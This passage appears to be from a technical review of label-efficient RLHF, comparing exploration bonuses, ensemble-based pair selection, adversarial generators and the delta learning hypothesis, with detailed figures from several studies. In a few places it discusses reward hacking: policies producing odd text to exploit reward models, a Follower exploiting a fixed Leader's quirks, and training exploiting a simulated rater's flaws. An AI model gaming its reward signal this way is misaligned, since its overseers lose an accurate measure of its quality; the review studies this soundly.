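| SELM, Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 33.2% | 34.7% |

Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift such win rates by three or four points, which is more than XPO gained. The SELM figures are somewhat more reliable because they are averages over three runs. Zhang and colleagues report that SELM improved Zephyr by 16 points, but ordinary DPO accounts for 14 of them. SELM also beat a version of DPO trained on twice as much data, which is the closest either team came to measuring label efficiency. The bonus needed tuning, since a very small $\alpha$ gave almost the same policy as DPO and a large one made SELM too optimistic to be effective.

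Cen and colleagues tested VPO on small artificial problems with 10 or 50 possible responses. With a suitable $\alpha$, VPO did slightly worse than a method without the bonus over the first 100 rounds but better in the long run. They also report that VPO did better than their baselines when training a language model to summarize.

Liu and colleagues ran XPO in their own setup, collecting new labels at every training step instead of in three large batches. With Skywork as the rater, XPO did slightly better than random pairs for the smallest model and worse for the two larger ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the rater, it eventually beat random pairs. SEA did better than XPO in every case, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ensemble, because SEA also generated more candidates and trained on the ensemble's own labels.

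### What the guarantees assume

In the XPO paper, Xie and colleagues prove that deliberate exploration can be necessary. Their example has two possible responses, and the starting policy almost never produces the better one. Ordinary online DPO can then keep missing it for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds if $\beta$ is 0.01 but only six if it is 0.05. The result therefore matters mainly when $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, is very small. SEA's experiments used a $\beta$ of 0.1, which is outside the range that the proof covers.

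They also prove that XPO finds a nearly optimal policy, and that halving its remaining shortfall takes about four times as many labels. The proof makes several assumptions:

- Raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The language model can represent the best possible policy.
- No policy under consideration makes any response more than a fixed factor more or less likely than the starting policy does.
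- A single mixture of responses can cover reasonably well whatever any of these policies might produce.
- Training finds the true minimum of the loss in every round, although the loss has no simple shape that would ensure this.

The number of labels in the bound also grows very quickly with the range of rewards. If the best response beats the worst 90 percent of the time, one factor in the bound is about 6,600. The result shows how the number of labels grows as the target gets stricter, but it doesn't predict how many a project would need.

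The SELM proof follows the same approach but covers a slightly different algorithm from the one used in the experiments. The VPO proof makes the stronger assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed, known features. Its bound grows exponentially as the penalty for drifting weakens, which is when exploration should matter most.

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, put a value on information directly. In each round, their learner chooses the policy that maximizes

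$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the policy}] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\big(\text{information gained about the environment}\big).$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the learner uses the policy that currently looks best. With a very large $\lambda$, it seeks information regardless of quality, like infomax. The formula can overstate how much a label reveals, because it counts the information in the underlying rewards, which the learner never sees, as well as in the rater's choice.

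Qi and colleagues prove that the learner's total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks toward zero. They assume that the learner starts with a probability distribution over possible environments and updates it exactly by Bayes' rule, and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their simplest bound also depends on the number of possible situations, which for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is about $10^{47}$ after only ten tokens of text. In the more general version, they therefore group similar environments, and the learner tries to identify only the right group. The proof does not cover replacing the exact distribution with an ensemble of reward models, which would be a rough substitute.

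### Generators trained to make reward models disagree

SEA selects from the responses the policy produces, but a generator can also learn to produce responses that the reward models in an ensemble score differently. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Adv-RM. Its generator learns to produce responses that one reward model, the target, scores highly and a second scores differently. A high score from only the target suggests that it has overrated the response.

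The method found low-quality responses that leading reward models scored highly. Adding these examples to the reward model's training data made later reinforcement learning more stable and produced better policies. Disagreement therefore helped improve the reward model, but the study did not test how much it reduces the number of human labels needed. Bukharin and colleagues note that the method misses a bad response if every reward model overrates it, a problem that Eisenstein and colleagues also found in ensembles. The method also takes about three times as much computing as standard RLHF.

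In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained two language models against each other to find comparisons worth labeling. The Leader answers a prompt, and the Follower sees that answer and generates an alternative. Training rewards the Follower for high variance across five preference models and the Leader for low variance. It also penalizes both models for drifting from their starting points. This setup is a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds.

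The researchers first checked whether disagreement indicated errors, with a language model as the rater. The five preference models trained on separate sets of prompts, which gave them more reason to differ than most ensembles have. On new comparisons, the ensemble was right 92 percent of the time on the tenth of comparisons with the lowest variance and 59 percent on the tenth with the highest. A wrong prediction had higher variance than a correct one 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This signal is useful, but part of it may reflect close calls, which tend to have higher variance.

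Training the two models nearly tripled the average variance, from 0.005 to 0.014. The researchers then set a threshold that only a tenth of the comparisons from the untrained models exceeded and counted how often the ensemble preferred the wrong response:

| | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons above the threshold | 10% | 34% |
| Above the threshold and wrong | 4.4% | 9.6% |
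| Above the threshold and wrong about a clear preference | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Wrong, regardless of variance | 34.3% | 19.4% |

A clear preference here is one that the simulated rater expressed more than 80 percent of the time.

Training therefore doubled the number of high-variance errors per comparison generated, but labels cost more than generated text. Above the variance threshold, the ensemble was wrong on about 30 percent of comparisons from the trained models and, by the figures in the table, roughly 44 percent of those from the untrained models. For clear preferences, the rates were about 22 and 26 percent. A project could therefore find at least as many errors per label without training a Leader or a Follower, by generating three or four times as many comparisons from untrained models and keeping those with the highest variance. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that the untrained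 models had a higher overall error rate. They did not retrain the preference models on these comparisons, so it is unclear whether either set would improve the preference models.

### When disagreement leads to odd responses

The easiest way for a policy to make the reward models disagree may be to produce text unlike anything in their training data. Labeling such text mostly confirms that raters dislike it. That is useful if the policy might otherwise learn to produce it, as in reward hacking, and the results of Adv-RM support this use. But the reward models learn little from these labels about choosing between two good answers.

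The clearest evidence of a problem is that a Follower trained against a fixed Leader in the Stackelberg game scored lower on all four measures of IFEval, a test of following instructions, than one trained against a Leader that was also learning. Formenti and colleagues suspect that it exploited quirks in the fixed Leader's answers instead of writing useful alternatives. The penalty for drifting evidently didn't prevent this.

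Worse responses can still be useful training data. When Liu and colleagues compared selection rules, choosing pairs by variance alone showed the rater the worst responses but produced a better policy than double Thompson sampling. All those responses came from the current policy, which had already learned to summarize, so they were probably weak summaries rather than bizarre text. An optimism bonus has less protection against bizarre text because it changes the policy itself and initially gives unfamiliar nonsense the same boost as an unfamiliar good idea.

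People may also judge odd responses less consistently than the simulated raters did in the tests of SEA, XPO, SELM and the Stackelberg game. A reward model can score two garbled summaries as easily as two good ones, but a person might choose between the garbled ones at random. The reward model being trained would then get a noisy label for a comparison that had looked highly informative.

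## Online training of Gemma with a 100-member ensemble

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, three of whom also wrote the 2024 DeepMind paper, reported an experiment that trained the policy, the reward model's backbone and the ensemble together as labels arrived. The 2024 experiment did not train the language model, and SEA trained its policy but kept the reward model's backbone frozen. When a 100-member ensemble was used to choose the pairs, training on fewer than 20,000 labels matched ordinary training on 200,000. The team also projected, far beyond its data, that a million labels would match a billion.

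### Four ways to use the same prompts

The policy started as a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, a Google language model, that had been fine-tuned on example answers but had not yet undergone RLHF. The training set had 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, math and reading comprehension. Labels arrived in batches of 64, one comparison per prompt. The simulated rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. It sampled its choice between responses using probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model. The win rate was the probability that this rater would prefer the trained policy's answer to the starting model's, averaged over 1,000 prompts kept out of training.

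Asghari and colleagues compared four methods:

| Method | What writes the responses | Which two the rater sees | When the models train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two random samples | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | The latest policy | Two random samples | From scratch, after every 25,600 labels |
| Online | The current policy | Two random picks from 16 samples | After every 64 labels |
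| Information-directed | The current policy | The two of 16 samples on which the ensemble disagrees most | After every 64 labels |

Each round of the online method went as follows:

1. The policy generated 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The rater compared two of the 16 for each prompt.
3. The reward model took one training step on the 64 labels.
4. The policy's update used the labeled pairs, along with the highest- and lowest-scoring of each 16 responses.
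5. The same update also used 64 further prompts without labels. The policy generated 16 responses to each, and the reward model's top two and bottom two formed the pairs.

The information-directed method changed step 2, so comparing it with the online method isolates the ensemble's effect fairly well. It also replaced the reward model's linear head with a small network, but that change did not help the other methods. The policy's reward came from a separate head, never from the ensemble, so averaging over members can't explain any of the gain here, though it might explain some of the gain in the 2024 experiment.

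The ensemble could still help in two ways. The pairs it chose determined what the reward model learned, and they also made up a quarter of the pairs used directly to update the policy. The policy may learn more from a pair of very different responses than from a random pair, even if the label is no more informative.

The comparison between offline and online training is harder to interpret because several things changed at once. The offline policy trained on random pairs of its own responses, while the online policy also trained on the best and worst of 16 responses and used twice as many prompts as it had labels for. Part of the gain attributed to online training may come from this heavier use of the reward model.

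### One hundred members that only choose

The reward model began as a copy of Gemma's backbone. Its main head, the point estimate, had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and produced the reward. The ensemble consisted of 100 pairs of small networks on the same backbone. In each pair, one network had two layers of 256 units with fixed random weights, and the other had two trainable layers of 1,024 units. Each member's prediction used the sum of the two networks' outputs. The fixed networks are the randomized prior networks that Osband and colleagues had used to keep ensemble members different from one another. By the researchers' count, these additions increased the number of parameters by well under 5 percent.

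Only the point estimate trained the backbone. The members then learned from the same 64 labels with the backbone frozen, so the differences among them had to come from their random weights.

With a frozen backbone, the heads can never disagree about two answers that have the same features. A backbone that keeps learning may avoid this problem. Once it learns to separate a correct answer from a subtly wrong one, the fixed random networks will start to score them differently, and the pair can be chosen for labeling. This follows from the design, but Asghari and colleagues did not measure how often it happened.

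The method chose a comparison by applying infomax to the 120 possible pairs among the 16 responses. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was negative or positive, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a rater's choice between them would give almost no information about what makes an answer good. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

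A second example used a question about a 1933 order on gold. The two answers in the highest-variance pair reached the same conclusion, and Asghari and colleagues say they supported it with different reasoning. But the answers also differed in format, since one was a bulleted explanation and the other mostly quoted the article. Zhang and colleagues found that format was a common cause of disagreement among raters, so human labels on such a pair might partly reflect taste.

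The researchers chose both examples with the initial ensemble, before training it on any labels. At that point the members are random functions of the backbone's features, so they disagree most about responses that the backbone represents very differently. The examples therefore show that the rule avoids near-duplicates from the start, but not what it selects after thousands of labels, when disagreement should depend on what raters have already settled.

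### A small constant that prevents collapse

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with what they call an affirmative nudge, a small positive number $\epsilon$ in the policy's update. For a response $y$ paired with $y'$, the update follows

$$\left(p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\right)\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

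together with a penalty for drifting. The factor on the right is the direction that makes $y$ more likely, and the bracket determines how far to go. Suppose the reward model gives $y$ an 80 percent chance of winning. Without the nudge, the update raises $y$ with a strength of 0.3 and lowers $y'$ with the same strength. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, chosen here only for illustration, the strengths become 0.35 and 0.25.

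Two simpler remedies, going back to a policy from before the collapse and lowering the learning rate, both led to lower win rates than the nudge. The researchers also tried training the policy directly on the labels, as DPO does. The best version of this direct training did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with the online method, so the reward model was important to the result.

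The paper doesn't explain why the constant works, and at first sight it shouldn't do much. If responses come from the policy's full distribution, pushing all of them up equally cancels out on average, because the probabilities must still add up to one. But these responses came from top-5 sampling, in which the model draws each token (a word or part of one) from its five most likely options. Write $S$ for those five tokens and $\pi(S)$ for their total probability. For randomly drawn responses, the constant's average effect at each token is then

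$$\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{top 5}}\big[\nabla\log\pi(\text{token})\big] = \epsilon\,\nabla\log\pi(S).$$

The nudge therefore raises the total probability of the five leading tokens. Lowering the probability of losing responses can reduce that total by shifting probability to tokens outside the top five, which are never sampled, so raters never judge them. A small, steady nudge could keep this shift from building up. This is only a plausible interpretation, and it is inexact for the pairs that the reward model selects as best and worst.

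### How much of the tenfold saving is due to the ensemble

After 20,000 labels, the information-directed policy had a win rate that offline training needed more than 200,000 labels to match. At five minutes per label, the 180,000 labels saved come to about seven and a half years of full-time work.

Unlike the method of 2024, this one doesn't seem to need more generated text than offline training to reach the same result. The online methods generate 32 responses per label, counting responses to unlabeled prompts, so 20,000 labels take 640,000 responses. Offline training generates two responses per label for the rater and, if its policy updates also use 64 prompts each, about two more per label for the policy, so 200,000 labels take about 800,000 responses.

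At any given win rate, the overall saving is the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{n_{\text{offline}}}{n_{\text{directed}}} = \frac{n_{\text{offline}}}{n_{\text{online}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{online}}}{n_{\text{directed}}}.$$

The first ratio on the right side of the equation is the gain from online training, and the second is the gain from the ensemble. Asghari and colleagues report only the product, which is slightly more than ten. In their win-rate plot, the periodic and online methods do much better than offline training, and the information-directed method does best. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, likewise concludes that periodic and plain online training help but do not match the information-directed method. Both ratios are therefore above one, so each accounts for only part of the saving.

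The split between the ensemble's contribution and that of online training can only be estimated roughly, from other work. An online method with random pairs needed two to five times as many labels as SEA. If the ensemble did about as well with Gemma, online training would account for the remaining factor of two to five, and an even split would be a little over three each. But SEA's saving also reflects some extra training on its ensemble's own labels, and the two projects used different models, raters and prompts, so either factor could easily be twice the other.

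The choice of baseline also makes the headline gain larger. Ziegler and colleagues were already labeling responses from updated policies in 2019, so a method that labels only the starting model's responses is a weak baseline. Periodic training is closer to common practice, but it can't beat offline training early on because its first 25,600 labels all compare the starting model's responses. No policy benefits from newer responses until 51,200 labels have been collected, well past the point of the headline comparison. A project that retrained every few thousand labels might get much of the online gain without any new algorithm, though it would have to train its models from scratch each time.

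The paper's text doesn't mention repeated runs with different random seeds. Luck alone is unlikely to produce a tenfold saving, but without repeated runs it is hard to tell how precise that figure is.

### From tenfold to a thousandfold

To project the saving further, Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rates with a curve of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels. The information-directed and offline methods each get their own $a$ and $b$. At $n = a$ the win rate is 50 percent, which means the policy is no better than the starting model. The exponent $b$ determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. If $b$ were 0.1, ten times as many labels would reduce the loss rate by about a fifth.

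Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels that match a given number of information-directed ones:

$$n_{\text{offline}} = a_{\text{offline}}\left(\frac{n_{\text{directed}}}{a_{\text{directed}}}\right)^{k}, \qquad k = \frac{b_{\text{directed}}}{b_{\text{offline}}}.$$

The two matches that the paper quotes are enough to work out $k$. Going from 20,000 to a million information-directed labels is a factor of 50, while going from 200,000 to a billion offline labels is a factor of 5,000. Therefore

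$$k = \frac{\log 5{,}000}{\log 50} \approx 2.2.$$

Offline labels would have to grow as roughly the 2.2 power of information-directed ones. Each doubling of the information-directed labels would be worth about 4.5 times as many offline labels:

| Information-directed labels | Offline labels to match | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 1.5 million | 29 |
| 200,000 | 30 million | 150 |
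| 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 |

Only the top row uses measured win rates for both methods. There are 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, so the offline curve stops at 200,000 labels. The bottom row extrapolates that curve by a factor of 5,000 and the information-directed curve by a factor of at least five.

Small errors in the fit grow large over such a long extrapolation. Suppose the offline curve is right at 200,000 labels and the information-directed curve is right at a million, but the true offline exponent is 10 percent higher than the fitted one. A million information-directed labels would then match about 460 million offline labels instead of a billion. If the true exponent were 10 percent lower, they would match 2.6 billion.

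A bigger problem is that the curve assumes both win rates keep rising toward 100 percent, which can't be right if some prompts have a short correct answer that the starting model already gives. When the trained policy and the starting model write the same answer, the simulated rater gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If that happened on a tenth of the prompts, no policy could get above 95 percent. The 9-billion-parameter model must also have limits, and in the 2024 experiment, where the policy and backbone were fixed, every method's win rate leveled off. As with the 2024 extrapolation, the calculated saving becomes infinite if the offline method levels off first. If the information-directed method levels off first, the thousandfold saving may never appear.

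There is still good reason to expect the gap to widen for a while, because offline raters judge only the starting model's responses. As the policy improves, its responses become less like those, so each additional offline label provides less information about which of its responses are better. Growth beyond tenfold is therefore plausible, but this reasoning doesn't support any particular number at a million labels.

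### Why choosing by variance may work better here

In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that infomax started well but ended far behind double Thompson sampling. The 2026 result is consistent with this, because infomax beat random pairs in both experiments and the 2026 paper reports no run with double Thompson sampling, which might have done better still. In the 2026 experiment, though, infomax contributed to a large saving late in training, where it had struggled before. Several differences between the experiments could explain the improvement, but the explanations below are inferences, since nobody has tested the differences one at a time.

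In 2024 the reward model only had to find the best of 100 responses, so there was little value in knowing exactly how bad a poor response was. The Gemma policy, however, learned from the worst responses as well as the best. The size of each update depended on the predicted probability that one would beat the other, so errors anywhere in the range of scores could distort the updates. Liu and colleagues found something similar with SEA, where choosing pairs by variance alone produced a better final policy than double Thompson sampling.

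Training the policy also changed which responses infomax could waste labels on. Gemini Nano produced the same kinds of poor responses throughout the experiment, so infomax could keep selecting them for labeling. A policy that learns to avoid a bad type of response soon stops producing it among its 16 samples.

The variances themselves were probably more reliable. If predictions are normally distributed, a variance calculated from ten members has a relative error of about 47 percent, compared with 14 percent for 100 members. The 2024 rule also selected the highest variance among 4,950 pairs instead of 120, and the largest of thousands of noisy estimates is often too high by chance.

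*AERO* (2026), a later method, uses Thompson sampling to choose one response and then, much as SEA does, picks the opponent whose chance of beating it varies most across the ensemble. Before picking, it removes pairs on which the members' average entropy is high, because raters are likely to be split on them. For some prompts the ensemble provides the label instead, and AERO picks the pair with the most confident average prediction. The filter could save labels with human raters, since infomax has no explicit way to avoid pairs that split them. But it will also discard any pair on which every member wrongly predicts 0.5.

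### Simulated raters and private data

As in the 2024 experiment, the same simulated rater supplied the labels and judged the results. The risk that training exploited the rater's flaws may be greater here because the policy could change much more. The usual drift penalty keeps a policy close to the starting model, but this one kept it close to a moving average of its own recent weights, so it could move far from the starting model in small steps. A second judge that had no part in training would help show whether the responses really improved, but the paper reports only the original rater's judgments. It also includes one math problem that the information-directed policy solved correctly and the offline policy got wrong, though the researchers chose their examples to be "simple and extreme."

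Human raters would also have to keep up with the training. The method retrains after every 64 labels, so 20,000 labels take 313 rounds. If 64 raters work at the same time and each comparison takes five minutes, rating takes about 26 hours, plus training time between rounds. This is feasible with raters on call, but Lambert describes data vendors delivering labels in large batches.

Other laboratories can't repeat the experiment exactly. The prompts came from an internal Google collection, and Asghari and colleagues state that their aim was "not to provide sufficient detail to reproduce our results". They don't report the values of the nudge, the drift penalty or the learning rates, which they found by trial and error. They tuned with the simulated rater's judgments on another 1,000 prompts. A project with human raters would have to pay for those judgments, since the tuned settings are unpublished.

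No replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the nearest independent tests are less encouraging. Oh and colleagues found a negligible gain over random selection in online DPO, and they released their code, settings and results for several seeds. But their method had no ensemble and no separate reward model, which mattered a great deal in the Gemma experiments. In Afrin and Shihab's small trial, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for three rounds on prompts where an ensemble of judges disagreed. It scored 0.023 higher on average than one trained on random prompts, but the gains for the three seeds were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069. The labels also came from the ensemble's own average, so the new data couldn't correct a mistake that the judges shared.

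There is even less published evidence from human raters. According to Stanford University's profile of Benjamin Van Roy, who founded the DeepMind team, Google products use the team's data-efficient technology to adapt language models to human feedback. The profile gives no figures and doesn't specify whether those products use an ensemble to choose comparisons or only other parts of the method, such as online training.

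## Whether the most uncertain pairs make the best training data

Infomax helped save many labels with Gemma, but it produced some of the worst policies in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which Davit Melikidze and colleagues at ETH Zurich presented at ICML in 2026. The paper compares nine selection rules. Training on the most uncertain pairs improved an 8-billion-parameter model less than training on random pairs. Two new rules did far better. They also use an ensemble's uncertainty, but they try to pair a very good response with a very bad one.

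### Nine rules in one pipeline

The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000 requests to AI assistants. For each batch of 64 prompts, the pipeline worked as follows:

1. Thirty open-weight language models from 12 families answered every prompt. The smallest had 0.5 billion parameters and the largest 671 billion, so the responses varied greatly in quality.
2. An ensemble of 20 heads on a frozen backbone scored the 30 responses. The mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$ of a response's scores gave it a lower bound $r-\beta s$ and an upper bound $r+\beta s$, with $\beta$ set to 1 or 2.
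3. A selection rule picked two of the 30 responses.
4. A Qwen3 language model with 235 billion parameters rated both from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the higher average won.
5. The heads trained on the labels collected so far.

The backbone was already a trained reward model, so the ensemble had a good basis for distinguishing strong responses from weak ones before it received any new labels.

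Melikidze and colleagues used the ensemble only to choose pairs. To judge each selection rule, they trained two new models on the pairs that rule had chosen. Both models started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on example answers. One was a reward model, which they tested on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The other was a policy trained with DPO, which they tested on math, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2.

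They also tested rules that need no ensemble. MaxMin has the judge rate all 30 responses and takes the best and the worst. DeltaQwen uses no judge and always prefers the answer of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The table gives the gains over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on the four policy tests and 0.290 on RewardBench 2, along with the judge's average ratings of the chosen pairs:

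| Rule | Policy, mean gain | RewardBench 2, gain | Rating of preferred response | Rating of rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| DRTS (new) | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| DeltaUCB (new) | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| MaxMin | +0.111 | +0.318 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
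| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.100 | 4.5 | 2.9 |

The researchers count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 on the policy tests or 0.02 on RewardBench 2. Infomax and double Thompson sampling both produced significantly worse policies than random selection. In reward modeling, infomax beat random selection by 0.019, just under the RewardBench 2 threshold. On three other sets of prompts, infomax beat random selection twice, by 0.021 and 0.031, and lost once, by 0.054, so it had no consistent advantage there either.

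The new rules' advantage for policies appeared with all four sets of prompts. It also holds without AlpacaEval 2, where the gains were much larger than on the other tests. Without that test, DRTS still gained 0.083 on average, compared with 0.036 for random selection.

The advantage in reward modeling is less certain. Across five random seeds, the average gain on RewardBench 2 was only 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as in the single run of random selection. DRTS's gains had a standard deviation of 0.025 across seeds, so a threshold of 0.02 is too low for comparing single runs. Tuning may also have raised the headline figures, because the researchers chose the ensemble's settings from 12 combinations by final benchmark score, while random selection had no ensemble to tune. If all 12 combinations were equally good and their scores varied that much, the best run would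 score about 0.04 above average by luck alone. However, DeltaUCB beat random selection by more than 0.02 with all four sets of prompts.

### How DRTS and DeltaUCB choose a pair

DRTS stands for double reverse Thompson sampling:

1. For each response, draw a random score between its lower and upper bounds. Take the response with the highest score.
2. Draw new scores for all the responses and take the one with the lowest.
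3. If both steps picked the same response, repeat the second. After a set number of failures, pick the second response at random.

DeltaUCB involves no random draws. UCB is short for upper confidence bound, and the rule picks the pair in which one response has the highest possible chance of beating the other:

$$\sigma\big((r_j+\beta s_j)-(r_k-\beta s_k)\big) = \sigma\big((r_j-r_k)+\beta(s_j+s_k)\big).$$

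The right-hand side shows that the rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted gap in quality. Since $\sigma$ is an increasing function, the rule pairs the response that has the highest upper bound with the one that has the lowest lower bound, unless a single response has both.

Suppose there are five responses and $\beta$ is 1:

| Response | Mean score | Standard deviation | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
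| A | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| B | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 to 3.1 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| D | −0.5 | 1.9 | −2.4 to 1.4 |
| E | −1.8 | 0.2 | −2.0 to −1.6 |

Infomax compares C with D, because the bounds put C's chance of winning anywhere from 5 to 98 percent. Double Thompson sampling compares A with B, the only responses that can rank first. DRTS compares A with E about two-thirds of the time, and otherwise replaces A with B, E with D, or both. DeltaUCB compares A with D, which might be even worse than E. If the judge then rates D highly, the ensemble's scores for similar responses will rise and DeltaUCB will stop choosing them as the bad example.

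Infomax and double Thompson sampling differ here from the DeepMind versions, which used each ensemble member's own predictions. Suppose one member scores two responses 3 and 2, and another member scores them 1 and 0. Both members give the first response a 73 percent chance of winning, so DeepMind's infomax would measure no disagreement. The bounds used here don't account for the scores rising and falling together, so they put the chance anywhere between 27 and 95 percent. Melikidze and colleagues added a penalty that keeps each member's scores centered near zero, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Some of infomax's poor results could therefore come from how they measured uncertainty.

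### The delta learning hypothesis

The new rules build on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposed that a pair of responses can improve a model even if the model already writes better ones, as long as the preferred response is better than the rejected one. The model learns the direction of the difference (the delta) and can improve beyond the quality of the preferred response.

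They first tested this on bold section headings, which are easy to count. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. After training to imitate responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO training that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

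The effect also appeared with general quality. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B SFT to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The trained model's average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's original preference data, which used much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o ratings, gave 63.0. The cheaper recipe used no ratings because it assumed the larger model's answer was always better. GPT-4o rated the larger model's answer as better on 80.5 percent of the pairs.

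They also proved a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier, where each model is a list of weights and its accuracy depends on how closely those weights point in the true direction $\theta^*$. If two teachers have weights $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ of length 1, then

$$(\theta_c-\theta_r)\cdot\theta^* = \cos(\theta_c,\theta^*)-\cos(\theta_r,\theta^*).$$

This is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate, even if both are poor. Moving a student toward the first teacher and away from the second therefore moves it partly in the true direction. The teachers' mistakes also push the student sideways, but with many weights those mistakes rarely point in the same direction as the student's.

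Later projects found the same contrast between imitation and preference training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, found that further training its model to imitate a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning made it worse, while training it to prefer that reasoning over even weaker answers made it better. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) likewise found that training a model to prefer a 4-billion-parameter model's answers over a smaller model's worked better than training it to imitate the larger model's answers.

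Widening the gap helps only up to a point, however. In the Tülu experiments of Geng and colleagues, gains grew until the difference in average ratings reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Pairing responses from a 72-billion-parameter model with those from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the policy worse, possibly because training also taught it to avoid the weaker of two excellent answers. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 responses per prompt and found that rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the mean worked better than rejecting the worst one. With one Llama model, pairing that response with one two standard deviations above the mean gave a win rate of 48.2 percent, about three points more than pairing the best with the worst. Pairing responses one and two standard deviations above the mean, a narrower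 gap, gave only 34.6 percent. The worst of 30 normally distributed scores is on average about two standard deviations below the mean, so DRTS with 30 responses is unlikely to go far past the best gap.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, that the quality of the preferred responses matters more than the gap between preferred and rejected ones. They also started from Tülu 3 8B SFT. When they kept the preferred responses the same and widened the gap, the score on AlpacaEval 2 rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. When they improved the preferred responses and kept the gap about the same, it rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

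A similar comparison in the ETH results points the other way. The rule behind the original UltraFeedback dataset has the judge rate four random responses, then pairs the best with one of the other three. Its preferred responses had the same average rating as those of DRTS, 4.75, but its rejected ones averaged 3.81, compared with 1.97 for DRTS. The resulting policy gained 0.036, compared with 0.127 for DRTS. Double Thompson sampling had even better preferred responses, but its policy gained even less. Pan and colleagues accept that DPO has little to learn from two nearly identical groups of responses, which may explain the result for double Thompson sampling. But it can't explain the weak result for the UltraFeedback rule, whose preferred and rejected responses differed by almost a full point on average.

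### A label for the reward model or for the policy

In the five-response example, the ensemble's mean scores give A a 99 percent chance of beating E. A label confirming this would add almost no information. Comparing C with D would add much more, so infomax picks that pair.

The policy, by contrast, starts DPO with an implicit reward of zero for every response, so it gives A only a 50 percent chance of beating E, and C the same chance of beating D. Both pairs therefore change the policy with equal strength at first. But the first pair moves it toward a very good answer and away from a clear failure, while the second moves it toward a mediocre answer. Infomax mostly chose responses from small, older models, which sometimes wrote excellent answers and often failed. Even its preferred responses averaged a rating of 3.7, below the 4.0 average for randomly chosen responses.

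The fresh reward model also starts without what the ensemble has already learned. Disagreement measures what the ensemble has yet to learn, so a pair on which its members agree can still be useful training data for the fresh model. This may be why DRTS did at least about as well as random selection on RewardBench 2.

The results for DeltaQwen and infomax are the clearest evidence that policies and reward models need different pairs. DeltaQwen produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model, while infomax produced the worst policy in the table and a reasonably good reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute DeltaQwen's poor reward model to a lack of variety in the data. If every preferred answer comes from one model and every rejected answer from another, a reward model can learn to recognize the two models' styles instead of judging quality. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026)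 separates the gap between two generating models from the gap within an individual pair. DeltaQwen sets only the gap between models, while DRTS tries to choose a pair with a large gap for each prompt and can use any of the 30 models.

A project doesn't have to use the same pairs for labeling and for training the policy. Asghari and colleagues used infomax, which selects the most uncertain pairs, to choose what their simulated rater labeled, but they also trained their policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. That may be why infomax worked for them.

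It is also unclear why anyone should pay for a label that the ensemble can predict with 99 percent confidence. DeltaQwen used no labels and still produced the best policy. Letting the ensemble label the DRTS pairs itself would be a useful test, but the ETH team doesn't report one. The nearest evidence comes from early experiments, in which using another reward model's scores as labels produced significantly worse policies than using the judge's ratings, even though that reward model did better than the judge on RewardBench 2.

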